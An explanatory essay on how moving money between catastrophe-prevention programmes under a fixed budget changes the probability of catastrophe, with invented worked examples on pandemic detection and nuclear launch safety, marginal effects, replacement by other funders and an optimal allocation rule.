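# Moving money between safety programmes: opportunity cost under a fixed budget and the probability of catastrophe

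## What a fixed safety budget is, and what a transfer changes

A safety budget is the resources an organisation has for making catastrophe less likely. These are mostly grant money for a foundation, but may be working hours for a research team or computing power for an AI laboratory. The budget is always limited, so whatever goes to one kind of safety work is unavailable for another. Judging what a grant achieves therefore means considering both the work it funds and the work it could have funded instead.

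Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend this year. It gives $6 million to a network that detects new pandemics early and $4 million to work to prevent the accidental launch of nuclear weapons. A board member proposes moving $1 million from detection to launch safety. How much would that change the probability of catastrophe?

### The terms

The *survival probability*, written S, is the probability that no catastrophe of the kind considered happens over a stated period, or one minus the probability of catastrophe. If the board puts the chance of a pandemic catastrophe or an accidental launch over the next twenty years at 12%, then S is 88%. The period matters because an S of 88% is worrying over twenty years but much more urgent over one.

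A *programme* is a line of safety work that can receive more or less money, such as the detection network. The *budget*, B, is the total, and an *allocation*, v, lists how much each programme receives. The foundation's current allocation is (6, 4) in millions of dollars. A *transfer* moves money from one programme to another without changing the total. The board member's proposal is the transfer from (6, 4) to (5, 5), and its effect is S(5, 5) − S(6, 4). If a new donor gave launch safety an extra million, that would not be a transfer, because detection would keep its money.

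The *opportunity cost* of spending money one way is the survival probability that the same money would have produced in its best other use. Leaving the disputed million with detection adds no expense to the foundation's accounts, but it gives up whatever survival probability launch safety would have produced with the money.

People can easily forget this even when they agree with it, which is roughly the complaint of abrahamrowe (2025) in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less*, a post about advising donors. Suppose an adviser persuades a donor to move $1 million from a project that does 95 units of good per dollar to one that does 105. This creates 10 million units of value. Another adviser creates the same value by persuading a foundation to move $1 million from a useless project to one that does 10 units per dollar, even though that project does far less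 good per dollar than the 105-unit one. abrahamrowe finds fairly strong the objection that the people who run the 10-unit project also have alternatives, and may have given up better work to run it.

Some of what a programme does takes effect at once and some of it much later. *Protection* is its effect on risks in the present period, as when the detection network catches an outbreak next spring. *Capacity* is the people, knowledge, tools and institutions that let later work reduce later risks, such as the epidemiologists who learn their trade on this network and design a better one in ten years. A transfer can raise protection while it drains capacity. A board that computes S over too short a period will never notice. (A full count also has to include how other funders, and the people whom the programmes protect, react to the move.)

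The *marginal effect* of a programme is the change in S from one more unit of money, given what the programme already spends. However good the detection network is, its marginal effect is small if one more dollar would pay for a sensor in a city that already has forty.

### Average effect and marginal effect

For a small transfer, the change in S is about the amount moved times the difference between the two programmes' marginal effects. Track records usually show the average effect, which is total achievement divided by total spending, and the programme with the higher average effect can have the lower marginal effect.

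Suppose the foundation's analysts know how much each additional million raises the chance of avoiding each disaster over twenty years. The numbers here are invented, and real estimates are far rougher.

| Million spent | Detection adds (percentage points) | Launch safety adds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 2nd | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 3rd | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 4th | 0.30 | 0.21 |
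| 5th | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 6th | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Detection has a much better record than launch safety. Its $6 million added 3 points, or half a point per million, while launch safety's $4 million added 1 point, or a quarter of a point per million. A board that rewards past performance would move money towards detection.

The proposal, however, is to move one million dollars from detection to launch safety, not to close either programme. That million is detection's sixth, which adds 0.05 points. It would be launch safety's fifth and add 0.20, so moving it looks worthwhile. Moving a second million would help less, because detection would lose 0.15 points and launch safety would gain 0.19. Moving a third would lower survival, because detection would lose 0.30 points, more than launch safety would gain. Launch safety is therefore the better use of the money only for the first two million dollars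 moved.

Returns can diminish like this because competent funders pay for the cheapest effective projects first, and because no probability can rise above one. The essay *Concave and convex altruism* offers a rule of thumb for diminishing returns, which is to spend on the option with the best marginal returns until another option overtakes it. Returns can also rise over some range. Half a detection network may detect almost nothing, in which case the first million would appear to achieve much less than the third.

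A medical example shows an extreme gap between average and marginal cost. *Cost-effectiveness analysis* (Baker 1999) works through figures from a 1975 article by Neuhauser and Lewicki on a cheap stool test for colon cancer. One test catches 11 cancers in 12. In a population of 10,000 with 72 developing cancers, a single round of testing finds 66 of them, at $1,175 each. Six rounds, which the American Cancer Society was then recommending, find practically all 72, at an average of $2,441 each. But the sixth round alone costs $12,494 and finds about 0.0003 of a cancer, or about $47 million per detection. After the article appeared, the Society reduced the number of tests it recommended.

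The $47 million comes from a disputed model. Burrows, in *The Sixth Stool Guaiac Test*, calls it the "$47 Million That Never Was". Neuhauser and Lewicki used an assumption about how repeated tests relate to one another to calculate what the later rounds would find, and that assumption also matters for catastrophes.

### Percentage points, proportions and products

A change in percentage points is the difference between two percentages. When the fifth million raises the chance of avoiding an accidental launch from 95% to 95.2%, that chance rises by 0.2 percentage points. A proportional change is the difference divided by the starting percentage. The chance of avoiding a launch therefore rises by about 0.2% of its starting value, while the chance of a launch falls from 5% to 4.8%, a proportional fall of 4%. All three figures are correct, but a fundraiser will probably quote the 4% because it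 looks largest.

To answer the board's question, the foundation has to combine the two risks, because what it wants is for the world to get through both. Suppose that they are *independent*, meaning that whether one disaster happens makes no difference to the probability of the other. Then the survival probabilities multiply. Say that the chance of avoiding a pandemic catastrophe is 90% with no funding and 93% with the current $6 million, and that the chance of avoiding an accidental launch is 94% with no funding and 95% with the current $4 million. Imagine 1,000 possible versions of the next twenty years. In 930 of them there is no pandemic catastrophe. Under independence an accidental launch is just as common among those 930 as anywhere else, so 95% of them, about 884, avoid both disasters. In symbols:

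S(6, 4) = 0.93 × 0.95 = 88.35%

After the transfer, detection has lost 0.05 points and launch safety has gained 0.20:

S(5, 5) = 0.9295 × 0.952 = 88.49%

Moving the disputed million from detection to launch safety raises the probability of survival, S, by about 0.14 percentage points, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 11.65% to 11.51%. The million adds a little under 0.05 points to S in detection and would add about 0.19 in launch safety. The opportunity cost of leaving it in detection is therefore about 0.19 points.

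Subtracting the table's entries would have given 0.15 rather than 0.14. The figures differ because stopping an accidental launch prevents a catastrophe only in futures that also escape the pandemic. When both risks are small, adding them gives a close approximation of the combined risk. For example, 7% plus 5% is 12%, while multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives the exact risk of 11.65%.

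The shortcut fails badly when risks are large. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, describe a world that faces two catastrophes, with a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other. Its overall chance of survival is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%, even though it adds 5 percentage points rather than 40. The first change brings overall survival to 3.6% (9% × 40%), and the second brings it to 3.2% (4% × 80%). Because overall survival is the product of the two chances, multiplying either chance by some factor multiplies overall survival by the same factor, which is 2.25 for the first change and 2 for the second. The rule for dividing a budget among several risks follows from this.

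Elga and his co-authors consider a decision-maker who divides a fixed budget, a hypothetical $100 million in their experiments, among independent risks. They assume that each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount. This simplifies the mathematics, but they acknowledge that it is unrealistic in most situations, where returns often diminish.

The other simplification is the assumption of independence, which can fail in either example. Neuhauser and Lewicki assumed that the next test still has an 11 in 12 chance of finding a cancer missed once, so that two tests miss one cancer in 144 and six miss one in 2,985,984. If some tumours bleed less often than others, the early rounds miss more of them, and the later rounds find more than the model predicts. For the foundation, a great-power war might make an accidental launch more likely and also cripple the response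 to an outbreak. The two disasters would then tend to occur in the same futures, and the chance of avoiding both would be somewhat higher than the product of the separate chances of avoiding each.

### What "fixed" means in practice

Few budgets are fixed for ever, but within a planning period one grant displaces another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to organisations working on humanity's long-term survival, gave the main track of its 2026 round a budget of $10–20 million. Applicants in that track compete for the same money, even though the exact total isn't known in advance. Over several years, a budget can grow substantially. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in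 2026. When a budget grows this quickly, a project that misses out one year may be funded the next, in which case the original decision only delays it.

Working hours are more strictly fixed than money. A team of five people working forty-hour weeks has 200 hours a week, and it cannot save unused hours for later.

Computing power is an intermediate case. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among research on making AI more capable, research on making it safe, and paying customers. The shares start at 50%, 5% and 45% and must add up to 100%, so an extra percentage point for safety must come from capability research or customers. The total stock of chips keeps growing, so a constant 5% share is a growing amount of computation. Gan cites a similar real commitment, OpenAI's pledge in 2023 to devote, over four years,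 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

A safety funder can also be shorter of staff time than of money, which a budget in dollars doesn't show. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on what it can do, and says its fields have more promising projects than people to work on them. lukeprog (2026), a member of its staff, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year. If that is right, the opportunity cost of a grant there is the other grants that the same person could have investigated in that time.

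Some readers doubted the post's claim. In the comments, Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well, and asked why the money did not go to them. lukeprog replied that some groups with funding gaps fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, some want money from other donors, and some are waiting for staff to look at them. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that AI safety has about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which he considered a light load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the ratio is not very informative, because much of the job is creating new organisations. Both of the funder's statements also come from recruitment appeals, which is a reason to discount them a little.

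Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that even where money was available, a senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring suffered. The overview *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that many research fellowships leave places unfilled, even though they often accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The ratio of money to staff also varies widely between funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Coefficient Giving with $1 billion of expected giving in 2026 and 70 staff, or about $14 million per head, and the OpenAI Foundation with $250 million and 2 staff, or $125 million per head.

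Money and skilled people can substitute for each other up to a point, since higher salaries attract candidates and training grants produce new ones after a few years. Within a single budget year, they are often poor substitutes. The foundation can move its million to launch safety in an afternoon, but an epidemiologist needs much longer to become a specialist in missile warning systems. If the launch-safety team cannot find anyone to hire, its fifth million adds almost nothing this year instead of 0.20 points. The transfer still gives up the 0.05 points from detection, so it lowers the chance of survival.

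## Counting the full effect of a transfer

The foundation's board found that moving $1 million from detection to launch safety would raise survival by 0.14 points, but it counted only the gain from launch safety and the loss from detection. A transfer can have other effects. For example, detection may train fewer epidemiologists, or another funder may fill the gap. Either effect could be larger than the 0.14-point gain, so the board needs a ledger with a line for each kind of effect.

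### The lines of the ledger

*Protection gained* is how much the money raises the chance of avoiding, in the present period, the catastrophe the receiving programme works to prevent. It depends on what that programme would do with the money. *Protection lost* is how much the transfer lowers the paying programme's chance of preventing its own catastrophe in the same period, which depends on what that programme would cut. Managers usually try to cut the least useful work first, but a long lease may force them to cut more useful work instead.

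*Capacity gained and lost* covers both programmes. The gains and losses rarely cancel out, because a programme can dismiss a trained team in a month but needs years to build another. A later section explains how to value capacity. For the ledger, the board needs only the probability of surviving the later period with and without the transfer.

*Interactions* are effects that appear only when both programmes change. One arises because the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk, so each percentage point gained through launch safety adds slightly less once detection has lost money. Others depend on what the programmes do. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, point out that averting nuclear terrorism might also help to avert bioterrorism, in which case cutting the programme against nuclear terrorism would raise both risks.

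*Replacement* is money that other funders move because of the transfer. A health ministry might refill part of detection's budget, or a donor who was about to support launch safety might decide that it no longer needs help. (Developers and rivals may react to safety work too, which is a matter for a later section.)

To combine these lines, write p₁ for the chance of avoiding the receiving programme's catastrophe in the present period and p₂ for the chance of avoiding the paying programme's. Write L for the chance of surviving the later period, given that the world has survived the present one. If the two present risks are independent, then

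S = p₁ × p₂ × L

and the exact effect of a transfer is

ΔS = p₁′ × p₂′ × L′ − p₁ × p₂ × L

where the dashes mark values after the transfer, once everyone has reacted to it. The two periods need not be independent of each other, because L already assumes that the world got through the present one.

Other funders' spending affects all three chances. If v is the foundation's allocation and w is everyone else's, the same difference is S(v′, w′) − S(v, w). The totals of v and v′ are equal because a transfer leaves the budget unchanged. If the other funders' budgets are also fixed, the totals of w and w′ are equal.

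### A transfer whose sign reverses

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risks are larger than in the earlier example. The chance of avoiding an accidental launch over the next ten years is 0.90, and the chance of avoiding a pandemic catastrophe is 0.80. If the world gets through that decade, its chance of getting through the next one is 0.95. Then S = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684.

The board considers a transfer from detection to launch safety that would raise launch safety's 0.90 to 0.92 and lower detection's 0.80 to 0.79. Without the later decade, the probability of survival before the transfer is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Counting only launch safety's gain gives 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.736, a rise of 1.6 percentage points. Including detection's loss gives 0.92 × 0.79 = 0.7268, a rise of 0.68 points. This is the 1.6-point gain minus a 0.9-point loss and a 0.02-point interaction, which arises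 because launch safety's extra protection now applies in slightly fewer futures.

A gain of 0.68 percentage points would still justify the transfer. But suppose detection closes its training scheme to save money. With fewer experienced epidemiologists, the chance of surviving the later decade falls from 0.95 to 0.94, a net figure that includes whatever launch safety's new staff contribute to later work. S is then 0.92 × 0.79 × 0.94 = 0.6832, which is 0.08 percentage points lower than before the transfer.

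Losing one point of later survival can cancel all of the transfer's gain. The world reaches the later decade in about 72 futures out of 100, so losing that point lowers S by about 0.72 points. The transfer breaks even when L is 0.684 ÷ 0.7268, or about 0.9411. It raises S if the loss of capacity lowers later survival by less than about 0.89 points, and lowers S if the drop is larger.

### When other funders fill the gap

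Now suppose a health ministry replaces half of the money that detection lost. For simplicity, assume this restores half of the lost protection and half of the lost capacity. With diminishing returns it would probably restore more than half, because detection would bring back its most useful work first. The three chances become 0.92, 0.795 and 0.945, and S is 0.691, so the transfer looks good again.

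| What the board counts | S before | S after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's gain, present decade only | 0.7200 | 0.7360 | +1.60 |
| Both programmes, present decade only | 0.7200 | 0.7268 | +0.68 |
| Both programmes and lost capacity | 0.6840 | 0.6832 | −0.08 |
| The same, with half the loss replaced | 0.6840 | 0.6912 | +0.72 |

The last row is still incomplete because it leaves out what the ministry's money would otherwise have done. The calculation combines the ministry's new spending on detection with its old spending on everything else, which adds up to more money than it has. Replacement raised the result from −0.08 to +0.72, so the ministry's money added about 0.80 points at detection. If it would have added just as much in its previous use, say on vaccine stockpiles, the true effect of the transfer is −0.08 again. If the stockpiles would have added half as much,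 the effect is about +0.32. The transfer breaks even when the previous use was about 90% as effective as detection. If the ministry would have spent the money on something unrelated to safety, such as a concert hall, S loses nothing and the effect stays at +0.72.

GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends several hundred million dollars in grants a year, has revised its treatment of displaced money twice. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) compares the three methods using an invented case. A charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have saved 250 lives with its $5,000. In 2011 GiveWell would have added the two costs and got $10 per life. From 2014 to 2016 it would have discounted the government's money by half, because the government's alternative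 would have saved half as many lives per dollar, and got $7.50 per life. Its 2018 method counts only the charity's $5,000 as a cost and subtracts the 250 lives from the benefit, so the charity saves 750 lives at about $6.67 each. The 2018 method matches the ledger because it compares the world with the charity's spending to the world without it.

The adjustment can raise or lower an estimate. Compared with counting all costs equally, it doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, because GiveWell thought governments and drug companies would otherwise have put their resources to less valuable uses. It reduced the estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, by a fifth. GiveWell thought there was only about a 40% chance that the next net distribution would go unfunded without the charity.

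GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) has more recent figures, from a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell estimates a 20% chance that one of two large international malaria funders would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell did not, and a 65% chance in Togo. It estimates that the Global Fund, one of the two, would get only about 14% as much value from its next best use of the money. If that figure holds for both funders, the chance of replacement lowers the grant's expected value by about 17% in Sokoto (20% × 86%) and about 56% in Togo (65% × 86%). In Sokoto, GiveWell rates the programme about 30 times as cost-effective as giving cash, compared with 11 times in Togo, and it calls replacement one important reason for the gap.

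Replacement therefore affects both sides of a transfer between safety programmes. The paying programme loses less if someone refills its budget, and the receiving programme gains less if someone else would have funded it. GiveWell's low value for displaced money may not apply here. Safety funders often choose from similar lists of projects, so the money that one of them diverts might well have gone to something almost as good.

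Replacement can also undo a transfer completely. GiveWell (2021) describes a donor who gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was already going to fund in full. GiveWell then spends $50 less on vitamin A and $50 more on bed nets, the next item on its list, so the donation in effect pays for nets. Similarly, money that a foundation earmarks for launch safety could end up funding something else if a larger funder is prepared to cover whatever launch safety still needs.

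Funders who expect others to replace their money may hold back and wait for them to do so. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) describes two funders with the same first choice of project but different second choices. If one holds back, the other funds the shared favourite and the first can spend its money on something else, but if both hold back, the project gets nothing from either. NunoSempere adds that funders who defer to one another can also leave a good project unfunded, because each takes the others' refusal as a sign that they know something against it.

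### Proportional changes

For small transfers there is a quicker way to do the sum. If the three chances change by the proportions a, b and c, then S changes by the factor

(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) = 1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc

When a, b and c are small, their products are much smaller still. Dropping the products leaves a rule that becomes exact as the changes shrink towards zero:

dS/S = dp₁/p₁ + dp₂/p₂ + dL/L

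The proportional change in S is the sum of the proportional changes in its factors. A small transfer is worthwhile when the recipient's proportional gain exceeds the proportional losses elsewhere. One percentage point is a larger proportion of a low chance than of a high one, so a point usually matters most where survival is least likely.

In the worked transfer, before any replacement, launch survival rises by 2.22% of its starting value, pandemic survival falls by 1.25% and later survival falls by 1.05%. The sum is −0.08%, which is a fall of about 0.055 percentage points in S. The exact fall is 0.081 points. (The approximate percentage and the exact number of points are both about 0.08 by coincidence.) The approximation gives the right direction but understates the size by about a third, because the gains and losses nearly cancel and the products that the rule drops are no longer small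 compared with the sum.

The rule can also get the direction wrong. If later survival fell to 0.941 instead of 0.94, the rule would give a rise of about 0.02%, but multiplying the three chances gives a slight fall. Adding the changes in their logarithms avoids this problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, but with only three numbers a board may as well multiply them.

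### Large transfers

A bigger difficulty is that the marginal effects change as money moves. In the earlier table of detection and launch safety, moving the first million brought a net gain of 0.15 points. Moving four million would take away detection's third to sixth millions, which together added 1.00 point. Launch safety would gain 0.39 points from its fifth and sixth millions and, if its returns keep diminishing, at most 0.38 from the next two. The net result would be a loss of at least 0.23 points, whereas a board that assumed every million had the same effect as the first would expect a gain of 0.60.

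Britain's National Health Service faced this problem with new hepatitis C drugs. *Pricing non-marginal budgetary impacts* recounts that the body that assesses treatments judged the drugs cost-effective, while NHS England judged them unaffordable. This should not happen if the test for cost-effectiveness measures what patients lose when the money comes out of other services. Lomas, Claxton and Martin (2018), in *Resolving the ‘cost-effective but unaffordable’ ‘paradox’*, conclude that the test did not reflect the scale of that loss. They compared the effect of spending at different levels of resources, using the fact that some local areas receive more than their target share of NHS money and others less. They found that estimates based on small budget changes understate the health lost to a large new expense.

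*Evaluating big investments in healthcare*, a 2017 University of Groningen post by one of the study's authors, explains why. A small cut can come from easy savings, but a budget impact of £772 million uses those up and leads to cuts in services that do patients much more good.

Lomas and his co-authors also find a benefit in spreading the expense over time, for example by borrowing against future budgets. If the invented table described every year's spending, taking $4 million from detection in one year would lose 1.00 point, while taking $1 million in each of four years would lose 0.05 points a year, or 0.20 in total. This would work only if launch safety could wait for the money or borrow it.

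Projects can also change one another's value. Martin and Pindyck imagine two certain future catastrophes, each of which would halve consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either one, but only 60% to avert both. If averting each costs 35%, each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but averting both leaves society worse off than averting one. Paying for the first makes society poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts more. In another of their examples, with three catastrophes, society should avert two, but neither is the one it should choose if it could avert only one.

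This mechanism hardly affects the foundation, which has already set its budget aside. Some of the paper's results are also the opposite of what the survival calculation gives. Martin and Pindyck find that a second catastrophe in the background makes society willing to pay more to avert the first, because it makes the future poorer and what remains more valuable. When either catastrophe would end everything, a larger second risk makes averting the first worth less, since the world may not be there to benefit. The paper's mathematical point still applies. When projects are large, the value of each depends on which others go ahead, so a board has to compare whole allocations instead of judging each programme separately.

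### Common counting errors

The easiest mistake is to count only the recipient's gain, which made a fall of 0.08 points look like a rise of 1.6. Grant reports encourage this mistake because the programme that received the money writes one, but nobody reports on the work that another programme had to drop.

Average cost per life saved can lead a funder to overestimate or underestimate the effect of moving money. GiveWell gives the example of a charity that could spend $1 million on bed nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives, and a further $2 million in safer areas, saving 250. The average over all $3 million is about $6,700 per life. A funder using this average would expect withdrawing the last $2 million to lead to 300 deaths, when it would lead to 250. If the funder then withdrew the remaining $1 million, they would expect 150 more deaths, when there would be 200.

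Counting one effect as both protection and capacity is harder to spot. Suppose the analysts for detection estimated its effect over both decades, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.79 already includes the outbreaks that a smaller staff will miss in the second decade. Also lowering L to 0.94 counts the loss of the same epidemiologists twice. Without the double counting, the transfer raises S by 0.65 points, so the board would have rejected a good transfer. Analysts can avoid this error by assigning each effect to the period in which the catastrophe would have happened, regardless of when the money was spent. If an epidemiologist trained this year stops an outbreak in fifteen years, that effect belongs under capacity.

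A similar double count can happen between organisations. If a project needs both a grant and a government permit, the funder and the government can each truthfully say that the project would have failed without them, and adding the two claims counts the project twice. NunoSempere suggests scaling such claims down roughly in proportion to the number of people or steps a project needs. This is sensible for dividing credit, but a board deciding on a single transfer should still use the whole difference its decision makes.

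Almost any programme looks worthwhile when compared with spending nothing. NunoSempere cites an estimate from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, that saving the world is worth $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of risk. By that standard, a $100 million project that removes one basis point of risk is worth 200 times its cost. But NunoSempere's median estimate for technical AI safety research is about $27 million per basis point, at which the same $100 million would remove almost four. That estimate is very rough, with a range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, but the relevant comparison is with what the money could achieve elsewhere. NunoSempere compares the choice to buying headphones, where someone who values a pair at $6,000 or more still shouldn't pay that much if excellent ones cost less than $500.

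The best alternative may also lie outside the two programmes. If a third programme could raise S by one point with the same money, a transfer that gains 0.72 points gives up 0.28 points.

### Lines that nobody can fill in

Few boards could estimate every entry with confidence. A reader of GiveWell's 2024 post asked whether its 20% and 65% figures had come "out of a hat". A staff member replied that they were subjective guesses, but that GiveWell needs a best guess to decide on grants. GiveWell publishes ranges around its guesses and has occasionally checked whether programmes it turned down found money elsewhere.

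GiveWell conceded in an earlier post that putting numbers on very uncertain effects can make an analysis less reliable, give a false impression of certainty and make it harder for outsiders to follow. It leaves some effects out of the calculation and considers them separately, such as whether a government will eventually take over a programme that donors started. Its published estimates also omit an organisation's ability to respond to unexpected events. Both are forms of capacity, the item that reversed the result in the worked example of a transfer.

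The usual reply is that leaving lost capacity out of the sum amounts to estimating it at zero, since the total is the same either way. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, reached this conclusion in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). The US road-safety agency had set fuel-economy standards for light trucks by weighing costs against benefits in dollars, but considered the value of lower carbon emissions too uncertain to include. Its lawyer told the court that the agency had placed "no value" on them rather than "zero value". "We fail to see the difference," the judges wrote. The lawyer had also admitted that the published range began at $3 per ton of carbon, so zero fell below every published estimate.

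The same argument returned in 2026, when the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from Resources for the Future, quotes the agency as writing that its old figures had given "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson told Axios that not monetising an effect does not mean not valuing it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). Carrier Management (2026) describes the change as setting the value of expected lives saved to zero. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, called this unprecedented.

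The agency's distinction is real if officials consider the missing effect in some other way before they decide. In the fuel-economy case, the court looked for this and found that the road-safety agency had not considered carbon qualitatively either. A board can test itself by asking whether its decision would change if the missing effect were ten times larger. If it would not, the board is treating the effect as zero, even if its minutes record otherwise.

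Zero is a fair entry when the board has no more reason to expect a gain in capacity than a loss, because the two possibilities roughly cancel. The court also distinguished an earlier case in which judges had let the agency leave out an effect when nobody had produced hard evidence that it existed. The reply is strongest when the direction of the effect is clear and only its size is in doubt, as when a programme closes its training scheme.

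In such cases the board can work out how large the line would have to be to change the decision, instead of estimating it precisely. For the worked transfer, before replacement, later survival would have to fall by 0.89 points. People who know detection well may be unable to say whether closing the scheme would lower later survival by 0.2 points or 0.4, but still be confident that the fall would be less than 0.89.

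The board may not know whether a transfer would raise or lower S. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that the indirect effects of our actions are both overwhelmingly important and inscrutable. He combines this with the maximality rule, which permits any option unless some alternative is better on every assignment of probabilities that one takes seriously. Suppose the board can say only that later survival after the transfer would lie between 0.93 and 0.96, since the new launch-safety staff might be more useful than the lost epidemiologists. The effect on S would then lie between −0.8 and +1.4 points. Under the maximality rule the board may make the transfer or refuse it, so the ledger does not settle the choice. Entering zero, or the middle of the range, would produce a verdict that the board's evidence does not support.

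Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop a way to decide anyway, by setting aside the consequences one is clueless about. This directly challenges the idea that every omission is a hidden estimate, because the omission is deliberate and follows a rule. In the version they call bottom-up bracketing, the decision-maker ignores everyone for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest (summarised by Impartial Partially, 2026, in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*).

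Under this rule, the foundation would make the worked transfer, but oddly it would do so for the sake of the very old. Someone aged ninety who does not expect to live to the later decade clearly benefits from the 0.68 points of extra protection now. A child who hopes to live through both decades might gain or lose, so the rule leaves the child out.

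## How separate risks and layered safeguards combine

The ledger covers one transfer at a time. A board setting its budget from scratch needs the best division of all the money, which depends on how the risks and safeguards combine. The world has to survive every risk it faces, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. A single catastrophe with several safeguards against it happens only if every safeguard fails, so its probability is the product of the safeguards' chances of failure.

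### Risks that must all be survived

Elga and colleagues solve the problem for several independent risks with constant returns. Each risk has a baseline survival probability sᵢ, the chance of surviving it if nobody spends anything. It also has an *addressability* aᵢ, which is how much that chance rises per unit of money. Spending vᵢ therefore raises the chance to sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ, and the board wants the allocation that maximises

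S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

where the amounts add up to B and none is negative. Elga and his co-authors also assume that the whole budget would be too small to eliminate any one risk.

The answer depends on the ratio cᵢ = sᵢ/aᵢ, which they call the *complacency* of a risk. It is the amount of money needed to raise the chance of survival from zero to its baseline at the current rate. If the baseline is 40% and each million dollars adds 10 percentage points, the complacency is $4 million. A risk has high complacency when the world will probably survive it anyway or when money does little to reduce it, and either is a reason to spend elsewhere.

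Because sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ equals aᵢ(cᵢ + vᵢ), the objective becomes

S = (a₁ × … × aₙ) × (c₁ + v₁) × … × (cₙ + vₙ)

No allocation can change the first bracket, so the board only has to maximise the product of the terms cᵢ + vᵢ. Call each of these the level of its risk. Suppose that one risk has level x, that another has a higher level y, and that the board moves a small amount t from the higher to the lower. The product of the two levels becomes

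(x + t)(y − t) = xy + t(y − x − t)

which is more than xy as long as t is smaller than the gap between them. The board can therefore improve any allocation in which a funded risk stands at a higher level than some other risk. It runs out of improvements when all the funded risks share one level and every unfunded risk is already at or above it.

The budget is like water poured into a row of connected tanks, and the complacencies are like the tanks' floors, which are at different heights. The water covers the lowest floor first and spreads to others as it rises. Any floor above the final waterline stays dry.

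To find the waterline, the board lists the risks from the lowest complacency to the highest. If it funds the first k of them, the common level is (B + c₁ + … + cₖ)/k, and the right k is the largest one for which this level is above cₖ. Each funded risk then receives

vᵢ = B/k + (c̄ₖ − cᵢ)

where c̄ₖ is the average complacency of the funded risks. In other words, a funded risk gets an equal share, plus or minus the amount by which its complacency falls below or above the average. The remaining risks get nothing.

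Addressability alone is a poor guide to where to spend. In the earlier example, the whole budget could add 5 points to the 4% chance of surviving the likelier catastrophe or 40 points to the 40% chance of surviving the other, so the likelier one is only an eighth as addressable. But its complacency is lower, at 0.8 of the budget (0.04 ÷ 0.05) compared with 1.0 (0.40 ÷ 0.40), so the first dollar raises S more there. The formula puts 60% of the money on the likelier catastrophe and 40% on the other, which raises the two chances to 7% and 56%. S is then 3.92%, slightly more than the 3.6% from spending everything on the likelier one.

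### A worked division

Suppose a very dangerous world faces a pandemic, a war and a volcanic eruption, and the board has a budget of 1. The numbers are again invented.

| Risk | Baseline survival | Addressability | Complacency | Best share | Survival with that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| War | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.65 |
| Eruption | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.60 |

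The pandemic has the lowest complacency, so the board spends the first 0.25 of the budget there, which raises its complacency to 1.25, the same as war's. The board then divides the remaining 0.75 equally between the two, bringing both to 1.625. The eruption receives no money because its complacency is already higher, at 2.00. The overall probability of survival is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.2535, up from 0.12 with no spending.

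Equal shares would give only 0.236, slightly less than the 0.240 from spending everything on the pandemic. The eruption should get nothing at this budget, even though it has a 40% chance of ending the world. Spending there would raise the chance of surviving an eruption at a rate of 50% of its current value per unit of money (0.30 ÷ 0.60), while the rate for either of the other risks is still about 62% (0.40 ÷ 0.65). The eruption should get money only once the budget reaches 1.75, which is enough to lift both of the others to level 2.

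### Diminishing returns

Let pᵢ(vᵢ) be the chance of surviving risk i when the board spends vᵢ on it. Returns diminish, so each extra dollar adds less to this chance than the one before. One more dollar adds pᵢ′, the slope of pᵢ, and so raises S by the proportion pᵢ′/pᵢ, the programme's *marginal proportional gain*.

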